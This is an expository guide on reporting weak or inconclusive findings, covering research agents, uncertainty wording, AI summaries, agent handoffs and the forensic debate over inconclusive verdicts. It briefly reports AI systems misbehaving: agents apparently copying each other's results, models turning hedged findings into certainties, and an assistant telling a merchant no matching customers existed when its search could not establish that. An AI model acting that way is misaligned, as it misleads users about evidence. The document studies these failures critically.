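Letting agents compare results makes their agreement less informative. The spread of estimates among Gao and Xiao's agents barely changed after they received written reviews from other agents, but after they saw the five top-rated reports, it fell by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure. However, when measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The agents seem to have been copying, since no statistical argument would justify both switches.

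Testing an agent on shuffled data can reveal that it finds effects everywhere, but it can't reveal a biased comparison. In the first section's example of volunteer schools, every rerun might give an interval near 6 to 12, and every shuffled copy might show no effect. The result would then pass both of Rewolinski and colleagues' checks even if tutoring hadn't helped.

A placebo test can catch some of these cases. The agent repeats its analysis on an outcome that the programme cannot have affected, such as test scores from the year before tutoring began. If tutoring appears to raise those scores too, the groups already differed before the programme. For one of Gao and Xiao's papers, 91 of 192 analyses reproduced the published effect with a significant result, but only one of those passed a placebo test. An agent with a result like that should report the question as inconclusive and name the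 design as the cause, because reruns would repeat the flaw.

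## Writing a weak conclusion or an inconclusive finding

An agent may run all these checks and still have no settled answer. To be useful to other people, its report has to state the question, everything the agent tried, which answers the data rule out, why the others remain open, and what data would decide between them.

The question needs to include the threshold, as in "Does tutoring raise scores by at least 5 points?", because "Does tutoring work?" has no definite answer. Stating the threshold also lets a district that uses a different one see that the finding doesn't apply to its own decision.

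The list of attempts should include failed and discarded runs. A failed run has no estimate, so readers only need to know what broke and whether the agent fixed it. For a discarded run, they need to know the estimate, why the agent dropped it, and whether the agent had seen it before dropping it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether "inconclusive" means that the planned analysis gave an interval of −3 to 13 or that the agent threw out an interval of 6 to 12 because it looked too good.

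An interval of −3 to 13 rules out a loss of more than 3 points and a gain of more than 13. The limit on the loss should reassure a school that was worried that taking pupils out of lessons would do serious harm. The report should also say that the trial was too small to show where in that range the effect lies.

The agent can often calculate how much more data it needs. With a standard deviation of 20, a 95% interval that extends h points on either side of the estimate takes

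pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 × 20 / h)²

For h = 3.5, this is about 250.

### When to state a lean

A weak conclusion is worth stating if it would change what a reasonable reader does and would still hold after changing any single analysis choice. How probable it has to be depends on the consequences of error, as explained in the section on thresholds.

For the interval from −3 to 13, the probability that tutoring helps at all is 0.89, assuming every effect size was equally plausible beforehand. The agent could therefore write "tutoring probably helps", but this wouldn't change the district's decision, because the district will pay only for a gain of at least 5 points, which has a probability of 0.50. It could change the decision of a district with free volunteers, where even a small gain is worth having. If the agent writes that tutoring probably helps, it should say which decision this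 applies to.

The agent should then reverse its choices one at a time. Suppose the estimate falls from 5 to 4 if the agent uses the other test, and also if it doesn't adjust for last year's scores. In both cases the probability of some gain is 0.84, still above the 0.8 that a weak conclusion requires under the earlier costs. But if leaving out pupils who moved away lowers the estimate to 3, the probability drops to 0.77. Unless there is a good reason to keep those pupils in, the agent should report this question as inconclusive too, and say that the finding depends on whether they are included.

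With ten choices, this takes ten reruns. It can miss two choices that only matter together, which the random combinations in the previous section might catch.

### Concluding the part that is settled

In the same example, every version of the analysis rules out a loss of 5 points, though the version that excludes pupils who moved does so narrowly, with an interval from −4.8 to 10.8. The agent can therefore conclude that tutoring doesn't cause a loss that large and leave only the size of the benefit open.

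Splitting a question can also show that the open part doesn't matter. Suppose the district will adopt tutoring only if it raises scores by 5 points and costs less than $500 per pupil. If tutoring turns out to cost $900 per pupil, the district won't adopt it whatever the effect on scores, so there is no need to recruit more pupils to measure that effect.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, tested an automatic version of this on answers by GPT-5.4. Their system breaks an answer into claims and writes a vaguer version of each. It keeps the original claim if the evidence supports it well enough, uses the vaguer one if not, and drops the claim if the evidence supports neither well enough. For example, if an answer says that two countries signed an agreement in Geneva in a particular year, but the evidence supports only the city, the system removes the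 year. The team used separate data to choose how much support a claim needs, so that the share of unsupported claims would probably stay below 10%.

| Policy | Claims kept, of 11,705 | Share of kept claims with support | Detail retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% |
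| Use vaguer versions where needed | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from judging claims separately instead of withholding the whole answer. Vaguer claims add little here. Each counts as 0.6 of a full claim, which implies that the system used only about 260 vaguer claims.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found a larger benefit from vaguer claims. It measured detail by how far a claim narrows the possibilities. For example, "born in London" fits about 20,000 of the 12 million people in a public database and scores 0.39, while "born in England" fits about 135,000 and scores 0.28. Across five models writing biographies, replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% compared with deleting them, and by 36% for GPT-5.2.

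Splitting can also mislead, because an agent that keeps dividing pupils into subgroups will eventually find one with an apparent effect. If tutoring does nothing, ten independent subgroups have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The split should therefore follow from the decision the reader has to make, and preferably from the decision rule written before the analysis.

### Three reports of the same trial

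This report of the tutoring trial overclaims:

> Tutoring raised test scores by 5 points, which meets the district's target. The result was not statistically significant because the trial was small, but a larger trial should confirm it.

It presents the best estimate as if it were the true effect and leaves out the interval. The prediction about a larger trial is also wrong. With the costs used earlier, adding 200 pupils to each group has about a 26% chance of supporting the claim and a 37% chance of refuting it.

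This one gives the right verdict and little else:

> The results were inconclusive. More research is needed.

It leaves out the cause, the fact that the trial ruled out serious harm, and what kind of research would help.

A useful version takes one paragraph:

> This trial does not settle whether tutoring raises test scores by at least 5 points, the smallest gain that would justify its cost. Tutored pupils scored 5 points higher on average, but with only 50 pupils per group, the data fit anything from a 3-point loss to a 13-point gain (95% confidence interval). Three other analyses estimated gains of 3 to 4 points, the lowest after leaving out pupils who moved away. All of them rule out a loss of 5 points. One run crashed before producing an estimate, and the rerun worked. A trial with 250 pupils per group would probably distinguish a 10-point gain from no gain, but might not settle the question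 if the true gain is close to 5.

The conclusion comes first, so someone who reads only the first sentence gets the right message. The district also learns what it can stop worrying about and what it would take to get a better answer. For readers with different stakes, the agent could add that the chance of a 5-point gain is about even, and state the assumption behind that estimate.

### Established scales

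Fields that report uncertain evidence often have standard wording for it. In medicine, the most common system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates how certain reviewers are about an estimated effect. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. Reviewers then check for five problems: bias, imprecision, inconsistency, publication bias, and indirectness, where the people or treatments studied differ from those in question. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the wording for each level: a treatment "reduces" a risk (high certainty), "probably" reduces it (moderate) or "may" reduce it (low), or its effects are "very uncertain" (very low).

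The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales to describe how certain its findings are. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90% to 100%, "likely" means 66% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. The confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Authors normally use the likelihood terms only when confidence is high.

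| | GRADE | IPCC likelihood | IPCC confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Certainty about an estimated effect | Probability of an outcome | Amount and agreement of evidence |
| The tutoring trial | "May raise scores", if reviewers rate it low for imprecision | A gain of 5 points is "about as likely as not"; some gain is "likely" | Low, with one small trial |

GRADE's "may raise scores" is a poor description of the tutoring trial because it suggests a benefit and doesn't mention the threshold. "About as likely as not" answers the district's question but doesn't show how much evidence supports the answer, which is why the IPCC needs its second scale. An agent can avoid both problems by giving the probability as a number and explaining the uncertainty as GRADE does, in this case by saying that the interval is too wide.

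### How readers take stated uncertainty

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested different summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19 with about 1,200 adults in the United States and Norway. In the United States, 37% of those who read a plain-language statement of uncertainty correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 33% of those who read GRADE wording and 21% of those who saw no explicit statement. In Norway, the figures were 53%, 42% and 42%. Including a margin of error also helped, but only 21% to 36% of those who saw one interpreted it correctly.

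The abstract concludes that plain language worked better than no statement and that GRADE wording didn't. The data don't support the conclusion about GRADE wording. For understanding whether the evidence was sufficient, GRADE wording had an odds ratio of 1.34 with an interval from 0.79 to 2.28, which the abstract calls inconclusive. That interval includes 2.05, the estimate for plain language.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that hedging made scientific conclusions only slightly less credible. In the study, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated conclusions in different wordings. Adding "might" or "the study suggests" lowered credibility by 0.14 on a five-point scale, averaged over people and models. Past tense, as in "the treatment was effective", slightly raised it. When asked how to report a finding, 64% of people chose "the study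 suggests" and 6% chose a flat statement, while ChatGPT-5 chose the flat statement in 52% of its answers. Many people disliked "might", and one remarked that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

The evidence on AI answers is less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, an old model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a single uncertainty score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people less likely to open links or search the web. Accuracy was 66% with no uncertainty information and 62% to 65% with it, and the differences weren't significant. With 48 people per group, the study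 can't rule out a change of several points in either direction. The scores were also unreliable because models often report high confidence in wrong answers, so readers may have had little to gain from them.

Wording also seems to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

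Another language model may also interpret these words differently than a person would. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models interpret terms such as "likely" much as people do, but assign them somewhat higher probabilities, with the largest gap for "possible". Including a number beside the word reduces the risk of misinterpretation.

### Caveats that disappear in summaries

Many people will see only a summary of the agent's report, and summaries often make findings sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five mostly small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, to reword single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Paraphrasing changed the stated certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings, and rewriting them as news changed up to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty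 as to lower it. On the X-ray reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These percentages are rough because another model judged the certainty, and people asked to make the same comparisons often disagreed.

Summaries of longer texts lose more of the original uncertainty. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a test on clinical notes, Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries kept 55% of the uncertain diagnoses. Of the diagnoses kept, 42% became definite and 43% retained their original level of uncertainty, so only about a quarter of all the uncertain diagnoses came through intact. Agents' own notes have the same problem. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that 62.5% of model-written dialogue summaries turned an unresolved ambiguity into an apparent certainty.

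Asking a model to be accurate isn't a dependable fix. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, all now superseded, with the original texts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of an overly broad conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Belem and colleagues found that instructions reduced changes in certainty but didn't eliminate them.

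The source text can make this worse. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts have become 23% rarer since language models came into use, although the timing doesn't prove the models caused the decline.

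*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, sensibly recommends stating the certainty of the evidence wherever the results appear, including the abstract and conclusions. For an agent, this means putting the verdict in the same sentence as the result. "The trial does not settle whether tutoring helps enough" is probably harder to distort than "tutoring raised scores by 5 points" followed by a caveat two paragraphs later.

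### Telling another agent why the work stopped

Uncertainty can also be lost when one agent passes its work to another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that a doubtful decision looks reliable once it becomes a tidy database query or table entry. A confidence score helps only partly, since it doesn't show what is wrong or what the next agent should do about it. They propose passing along some of the first model's internal state. That might preserve more information, but a person checking the work couldn't read it.

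Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, use words instead. They built their system for an assistant that helps online merchants at Shopify, an e-commerce company. A coordinator running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes requests to smaller, specialised sub-agents. If a sub-agent can't carry out a request, it returns one of four reasons and a short explanation:

- The request is ambiguous, so the coordinator should ask what the merchant means.
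- Information is missing, so the coordinator should ask for it.
- The sub-agent lacks the capability, so the coordinator should explain the limit and suggest an alternative.
- The request belongs to another sub-agent, so the coordinator should send it there.

In one example, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The original sub-agent couldn't filter by sex or age, so it searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old". It found none, and the assistant told the merchant that there were no such customers, although the search couldn't establish that. The EARS sub-agent reported that the filters were unavailable, and the assistant offered to search by purchases or location instead.

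To train the sub-agents, Xie and colleagues had four language models label real requests and accepted an abstention label only if all four agreed. On 4,000 test requests, training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%, while just describing the four reasons in the prompt raised it to 70.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, which received far more requests it couldn't carry out than the one that analyses sales. In a separate test on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the assistant's responses as successful, up from 71.5%. The sub-agents were right 93% of the time when they abstained, but they abstained in only 70% of the cases where they should have.

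Xie and colleagues didn't test a sub-agent that abstains without giving a reason, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed. Their categories are also for requests that a sub-agent can't carry out, whereas the tutoring analysis ran but was inconclusive. A research agent would need further categories for the causes of inconclusive evidence, each with its own next step. For the tutoring trial, the agent could write, "The trial had too few pupils. I recommend recruiting 200 more per group, or stopping if that would cost more than the answer is worth."

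## Whether inconclusive findings count as errors in forensic science

Forensic scientists have argued since about 2019 over whether an examiner who reports a comparison as inconclusive was right to stop there or made an error. American courts ask for the error rate of a forensic method, and because examiners often report inconclusive findings, that rate can depend on how those findings are counted. In one large study of bullet comparisons, the error rate for bullets from different guns is 0.7% if inconclusives count as correct and 66% if they count as errors.

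### How examiners reach a verdict

A firearms examiner compares a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene with one from a suspect's gun. The examiner first compares class characteristics, the features that every gun of a given design shares, such as the number, width and direction of the grooves in the barrel. If these differ, the examiner reports an elimination, meaning that the items came from different guns. If they match, the examiner compares individual characteristics, the fine marks that a particular gun leaves on metal.

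The guidelines of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) allow an identification when the marks agree more closely than marks from different guns could, and an elimination when the marks disagree significantly. Anything in between is inconclusive. Inconclusive findings are graded A if they lean towards identification, B if they lean neither way, and C if they lean towards elimination.

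Fingerprint examiners first decide whether a print from a crime scene has enough detail to be worth comparing. If it does, they compare it with a known person's print and report an identification, an exclusion (also called an elimination) or an inconclusive result.

None of these definitions specifies how much agreement is enough, and laboratories add their own rules. The FBI, for instance, does not let its examiners eliminate a gun based on individual characteristics unless they have a firearm of the same make and model available. Without one, they must call a comparison of two bullets from different guns of the same model inconclusive, however different the marks look.

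### What black-box studies found

In a black-box study, researchers prepare pairs of items whose source they know, send them to examiners, and record their answers but not their reasoning. Such studies matter in court because, under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges should consider a technique's "known or potential rate of error".

Early firearms studies made the task too easy. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, describe a design in which every questioned bullet matched one of the known guns. In one such study, examiners failed to match only 8 of 7,605 bullets. When Knapp and Garvin included bullets with no match in a small 2012 study, examiners judged 60 of 430 comparisons inconclusive. They also wrongly matched 21 different-source pairs and correctly eliminated only 32. One explanation is that many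 examiners assumed a match had to exist.

Three later studies provide most of the numbers in the dispute. In 2011, Ulery and colleagues had 169 fingerprint examiners each judge about 100 pairs of prints. In 2014, Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory gave 218 examiners 15 cartridge-case comparisons each, ten of which involved cases fired from different guns. The FBI and the Ames Laboratory then ran a study with fewer examiners (173) but more comparisons, which Monson and colleagues published in 2023. Luby and Kadane (2025) reanalysed the fingerprint and bullet data in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*.

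| Study | Same-source pairs called inconclusive | Different-source pairs called inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases, 2014 | About 1% | 34% |
| Bullets, 2023 | 288 of 1,405 (20%) | 1,861 of 2,842 (65%) |
| Cartridge cases, 2023 | 339 of 1,420 (24%) | 1,434 of 2,835 (51%) |
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 7,264 of 11,578 (63%) | 1,590 of 5,543 (29%) |

The 1% is inferred from the overall inconclusive rate of 23% and the mix of pairs. The fingerprint counts include prints that examiners rejected as too poor to compare.

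Firearms examiners were much more likely to answer "inconclusive" when the bullets came from different guns, while fingerprint examiners were much more likely to do so when the prints came from the same finger. This could reflect a real difference between the fields, but it could also come from the choice of test items. The fingerprint researchers deliberately included poor-quality prints, while the bullets were all one brand and were fired from a few types of gun.

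### Counting the same answers in different ways

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different sources and return 10 false identifications, 500 inconclusives and 490 eliminations.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Left out | 10 / 500 | 2% |
| Half an error each | (10 + 250) / 1,000 | 26% |
| Errors | (10 + 500) / 1,000 | 51% |
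| Same as eliminations | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |

The last rule gives 1% here because elimination is the right answer for different-source pairs. For same-source pairs, it counts every inconclusive as an error.

Published black-box studies usually include inconclusive findings in the total but not among the errors, which in effect counts them as correct. In 2016, a panel of presidential science advisers recommended leaving them out of the total. Giving each inconclusive finding half credit is a compromise between full credit and none.

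Each of these rates measures something worth knowing. The 1% is how often examiners link a bullet to the wrong gun. The 2% is how often they do so when they reach a conclusion, which is the selective risk from the section on thresholds, at a coverage of 50%. The 51% is how often a comparison fails to produce the right answer, and presenting it as the chance of falsely incriminating someone would be badly misleading.

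Here are the corresponding rates for the 2023 firearms study, as Dorfman and Valliant calculate them.

| | Correct | Left out | Errors | Same as eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 0.70% | 2.04% | 66.19% | 0.70% |
| Bullets, same gun | 2.92% | 3.67% | 23.42% | 23.42% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.92% | 1.86% | 51.50% | 0.92% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1.76% | 2.31% | 25.63% | 25.63% |

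The rules for counting inconclusives matter less when inconclusives are rare. In a handwriting study, 86 examiners made 3,713 judgements of samples by different writers, and in 114 of them (3.1%) wrongly concluded that the samples had the same writer. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that inconclusives should be excluded from the total, which raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had not counted inconclusives as correct, since these add to neither the error rate nor the rate of correct answers, and that they had also published the 3.6% figure.

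Kukucka also disagreed with Hicklin and colleagues about weak conclusions. Kukucka wanted a wrong "probably the same writer" to count as an error, just as a wrong "definitely" does. Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use the two levels to convey different strengths of evidence. A score that penalizes both equally gives an examiner no reason to write "probably".

An inconclusive answer can itself be evidence, which none of the counting rules shows. If examiners in the invented example call 20% of same-source pairs and 50% of different-source pairs inconclusive, that answer favours different sources by 2.5 to 1. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of different sources at 71%. But examiners often phrase such a result as "could not be excluded", which a jury may well take as evidence against the defendant. Luby and Kadane cite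 a warning by Sinha and Gutierrez that prosecutors may use inconclusive results as evidence of guilt.

### Can an inconclusive answer be wrong?

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in a 2020 paper that some inconclusives are errors. They pointed out that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" every time gets a perfect score under the usual counting rule. They also noted that examiners often disagree about the same pair of marks. If some call it an identification and others call it inconclusive, then in their view some must be mistaken, because the marks either contain enough information for a verdict or they don't.

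One proposal is to label every test pair as same source, different source or inconclusive. The researchers know which gun fired each bullet but not whether the marks are good enough to support a conclusion, so a panel of independent experts or a majority of the participants would choose the label. Answering "inconclusive" on a pair labelled "same source" would then be an error, and so would making an identification on a pair labelled "inconclusive".

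Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, agree that examiners can abuse the "inconclusive" category but reject counting inconclusive findings as errors. They argue that two bullets either came from the same gun or they didn't, and "inconclusive" describes what an examiner can tell about them, not a third possibility. An examiner who claims neither possibility hasn't made a false claim. Disagreement between examiners shows only that some are more assertive than others.

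The labels can also mark good work as an error. Suppose ten examiners compare two bullets from the same gun, seven call the pair inconclusive, and three correctly identify it. A majority vote would count the three correct answers as errors. Examiners scored this way would learn to guess what their colleagues will answer. Weller and Morris had raised this objection earlier, and Dror and Scurich had replied that a correct answer without a justified basis is still a mistake. That is true of a lucky guess, but the three may have seen something the other seven missed, and the vote doesn't show which happened.

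Biedermann and Kotsoglou also argue that more than one verdict can be proper for a given pair of items. Two examiners may agree that the probability of a common source is 0.85 and still reach different verdicts, because one requires a probability of 0.8 to give a conclusive answer and the other requires 0.9. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (2019) makes a related argument from decision theory, that "inconclusive" can be defined as precisely as the other two verdicts.

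Dror and Scurich are right that "there is not enough information" can be false. It would be false for a tutoring interval of 6 to 12, but we can tell only because the district wrote down beforehand what would count as enough. Without a written rule, a majority vote mostly measures the profession's habits.

Measurement might provide a better standard. Dorfman and Valliant describe an ideal system that scores the similarity of two bullets and knows how often each score occurs when the bullets come from the same gun and when they come from different guns. The ratio of those frequencies measures how strongly the score favours one possibility over the other. The system could call a pair inconclusive when the ratio is below 8 to 1 in either direction. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" on a pair with a ratio of 3,000 to 1 would then be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

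An experiment by Mattijssen and colleagues suggests that examiners miss usable information. On one type of mark from one model of pistol, an algorithm classified every pair and got 1.25% wrong. Examiners who saw some of the same pairs called 28.2% of them inconclusive. However, the algorithm used detailed scans, and examiners normally have more than one type of mark to go on.

### Skill and caution

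*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arkes and Koehler (2021) also hold that inconclusives are neither correct nor incorrect. They recommend signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can distinguish two things from how much evidence they require before answering. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner with an inconclusive option has two thresholds. Similarity above the upper threshold leads to an identification, below the lower one to an elimination, and between them to an inconclusive.

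The invented numbers fit this model if perceived similarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for different sources and 3.17 for the same source. An examiner who identifies when similarity is above 2.33 and eliminates when it is below about −0.03 will produce the rates in the first two rows. If the examiner raises the lower threshold to 0.84, the rates change to those in the last two rows.

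| Lower threshold | True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | Different | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| −0.03 | Same | 80% | 20% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.84 | Different | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 0.84 | Same | 80% | 19% | 1% |

The change cut the examiner's inconclusives on different-source pairs from 50% to 19%, with the same eyesight and training, but it also raised false eliminations from under 0.1% to 1%. An inconclusive is no longer evidence for or against a common source.

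This makes it hard to treat a high inconclusive rate as a sign of incompetence, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are in the right place. At the upper threshold in this model, the evidence favours the same source by about 11 to 1. At the original lower threshold, it favours different sources by about 165 to 1. The examiner thus demands far stronger evidence to clear a suspect's gun than to implicate it. If a false identification is the worse mistake, the examiner should instead demand stronger evidence to implicate the gun.

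Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, found this kind of imbalance in real data. They expected "inconclusive" to be equally common for same-source and different-source pairs, since it is supposed to mean the marks are uninformative. In studies of mainly American and Canadian examiners, "inconclusive" was much more common for different-source pairs, but in a European study the two rates were similar.

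Laboratory rules explain part of the gap. The FBI's rules forbade eliminations on individual characteristics, and a simulation by Hofmann and colleagues estimated that the eight FBI examiners in one study called about 79% of different-source comparisons inconclusive. But Baldwin and colleagues asked all their participants to follow one set of rules, and the gap remained, although some participants said they could not or did not comply. Training, the reporting scale and the legal system may also contribute. The European examiners' rates of wrong identifications and eliminations were roughly ten times higher, so the gap does not simply reflect greater skill on their part. Their study was also a proficiency test, which may have been harder.

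Hofmann and colleagues recommend that courts hear how often a given verdict is wrong. In Baldwin's data, about 2% of identifications were wrong, while only 0.7% of the pairs that examiners eliminated or called inconclusive came from the same gun. Hofmann and colleagues take this as a bias against defendants. However, the study had twice as many different-source pairs as same-source pairs, which raises the share of identifications that are wrong. With equal numbers of each, the figures would be about 1.0% and 1.4%, and the apparent bias would reverse. Swofford and colleagues point out that such rates depend on the mix of pairs that a study's designers choose. The gap in inconclusive rates is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on the mix.

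Signal detection theory also leaves out what happens to the people involved, a criticism Sinha and Gutierrez make of Arkes and Koehler's approach. If examiners can't clear a gun that didn't fire the bullet, an innocent suspect loses evidence in their favor, whether or not anyone calls the result an error.

### Examiners who know it is a test

Dorfman and Valliant argue that inconclusives undermine the published error rates even if they aren't errors. People use black-box studies as samples to estimate the error rate in ordinary casework. Survey researchers worry when respondents skip questions, because those who skip may differ from those who answer. Examiners may likewise answer "inconclusive" to skip a hard question, though the answer may also be a considered judgement about poor marks.

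Examiners in these studies have a motive to answer "inconclusive". They know they are being tested and that their profession's reputation depends on the results. A false identification damages that reputation, while an inconclusive answer doesn't affect the error rate as it is usually calculated. In casework, other information may push the same examiner towards an identification. Luby and Kadane note that examiners might instead take more risks in a study, because a mistake there doesn't send anyone to prison.

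The study's results put rough limits on how much higher the false identification rate could be in casework. For bullets from different guns, the study had 20 false identifications and 1,861 inconclusives. If 5% of those inconclusives would have been identifications in casework, the false identification rate would be 4.0% instead of 0.7%. If examiners had identified all 268 pairs they graded as leaning towards identification, it would be 10%. That is a more realistic worst case than 66%, which counts every inconclusive as an error, including the 745 that leaned towards the right answer.

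Participation was a problem too. The examiners were volunteers, and of the 256 who received a first package, 32% never returned any results and another 32% dropped out before finishing. The study's report attributed these losses largely to busy schedules, but Dorfman and Valliant point out that this assumes busy examiners make no more mistakes than others.

When the examiners who stayed in the study saw the same bullets again, they repeated their earlier verdict 79% of the time for same-source pairs and 65% for different-source pairs. For many pairs, then, an "inconclusive" verdict depended partly on when the examiner looked at the marks.

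Besides objective measurements, Dorfman and Valliant propose slipping test items into ordinary casework so that examiners don't know which cases are tests. A few laboratories have started doing this, but it is difficult because each fake case has to look real to an examiner who handles real ones every day.

### Is it the item or the examiner?

Luby and Kadane look for an answer in the pattern of inconclusives across a whole study. Suppose eight examiners each judge the same four pairs, and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners called every pair inconclusive and the other six called none inconclusive, the examiners are the cause. If all eight called the same pair inconclusive and reached conclusions on the other three, that pair is the cause.

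Real data are somewhere in between. To measure where, they calculate the share of inconclusives for each examiner and for each item, find how much each set of shares varies, and take the ratio

r = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

In the example with two timid examiners r is 1, and in the example with one bad pair it is 0. They then treat r as the fraction of inconclusives to blame on examiners:

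failure rate = error rate + r × inconclusive rate

For the 1,000 invented pairs, an r of 0.2 gives a failure rate of 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 11%.

The simple version of r has a flaw when examiners see different items, since one of them may just have received harder pairs. Luby and Kadane therefore also fit a model from educational testing, where exam questions differ in difficulty and students in ability. Each examiner i has a tendency to reach a conclusion, θᵢ, each item j has a tendency to allow one, ζⱼ, and

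probability of a conclusion = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ + ζⱼ)))

The ratio then uses the variances of θ and ζ. The bullet rows below cover only examiners who made at least one elimination based on individual characteristics.

| | r, simple | r, model | Reported error rate | Failure rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 0.07 | 0.07 | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
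| Bullets, same gun | 0.53 | 0.37 | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.8% | 50.7% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed on which pairs were inconclusive. For bullets from different guns, the answer depended much more on who was looking.

The simple ratio is unreliable for small samples. Each examiner saw only about eight same-gun bullet pairs, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.02 between examiners with identical habits. The observed variance was 0.036. The model accounts for this chance variation, which is probably one reason its ratio is lower.

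The model also works poorly for examiners who never made such eliminations. They called nearly every different-gun pair inconclusive, which left hardly any variation to divide up. The simple ratio for this group is 0.25 and the model's is 0.995, but neither is very informative. Luby and Kadane attribute such gaps to the different sets of items that examiners received. But the model's figure depends on an estimated variance of 261 between examiners, compared with 9 in the other group, and nearly identical answers can't support that estimate.

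A larger problem is that r depends on which items the researchers chose. If they add some unreadable fingerprints and some perfect ones, the variance between items rises and r falls, even though the examiners are the same. r also doesn't reflect habits that all the examiners share. If every examiner in a study worked under a rule against eliminations, they would all call the different-gun pairs inconclusive. There would be no variance between examiners, and the method would wrongly attribute the inconclusive findings to the bullets.

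Disagreement also doesn't show who is at fault. An examiner who reports few inconclusives may be skilled or reckless, and the ratio r is the same in both cases. The ratio is useful for checking whether different people mean the same thing by "inconclusive", but adding it to an error rate seems like a mistake.

### Following the method and telling sources apart

Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) think the dispute conflates two questions. The first, conformance, is whether the analyst followed the method. The second, performance, is how well the method distinguishes same-source from different-source pairs when analysts follow it.

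Suppose a laboratory's written procedure requires 12 matching features for a fingerprint identification. The table shows which verdicts conform to the procedure, assuming the criteria for an elimination aren't met.

| Verdict | 14 matching features | 8 matching features |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Appropriate, even if it turns out wrong | Inappropriate, even if it turns out right |
| Inconclusive | Inappropriate | Appropriate |

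An inconclusive finding can therefore be inappropriate without being incorrect. This approach keeps the sound part of Dror and Scurich's position, that an examiner can be wrong to withhold a verdict, but replaces the vote with a written rule. It also covers lucky guesses, since an identification based on 8 features breaks the rule even if it turns out to be correct.

Many examiners have no such rule to follow, which weakens this approach. AFTE's standard for an identification relies on the examiner's own sense of how similar marks from different guns can be, so it is hard to show that an examiner misapplied it. Swofford and colleagues accept that a laboratory without detailed written procedures is unlikely to be able to show that its results come from a reliable method.

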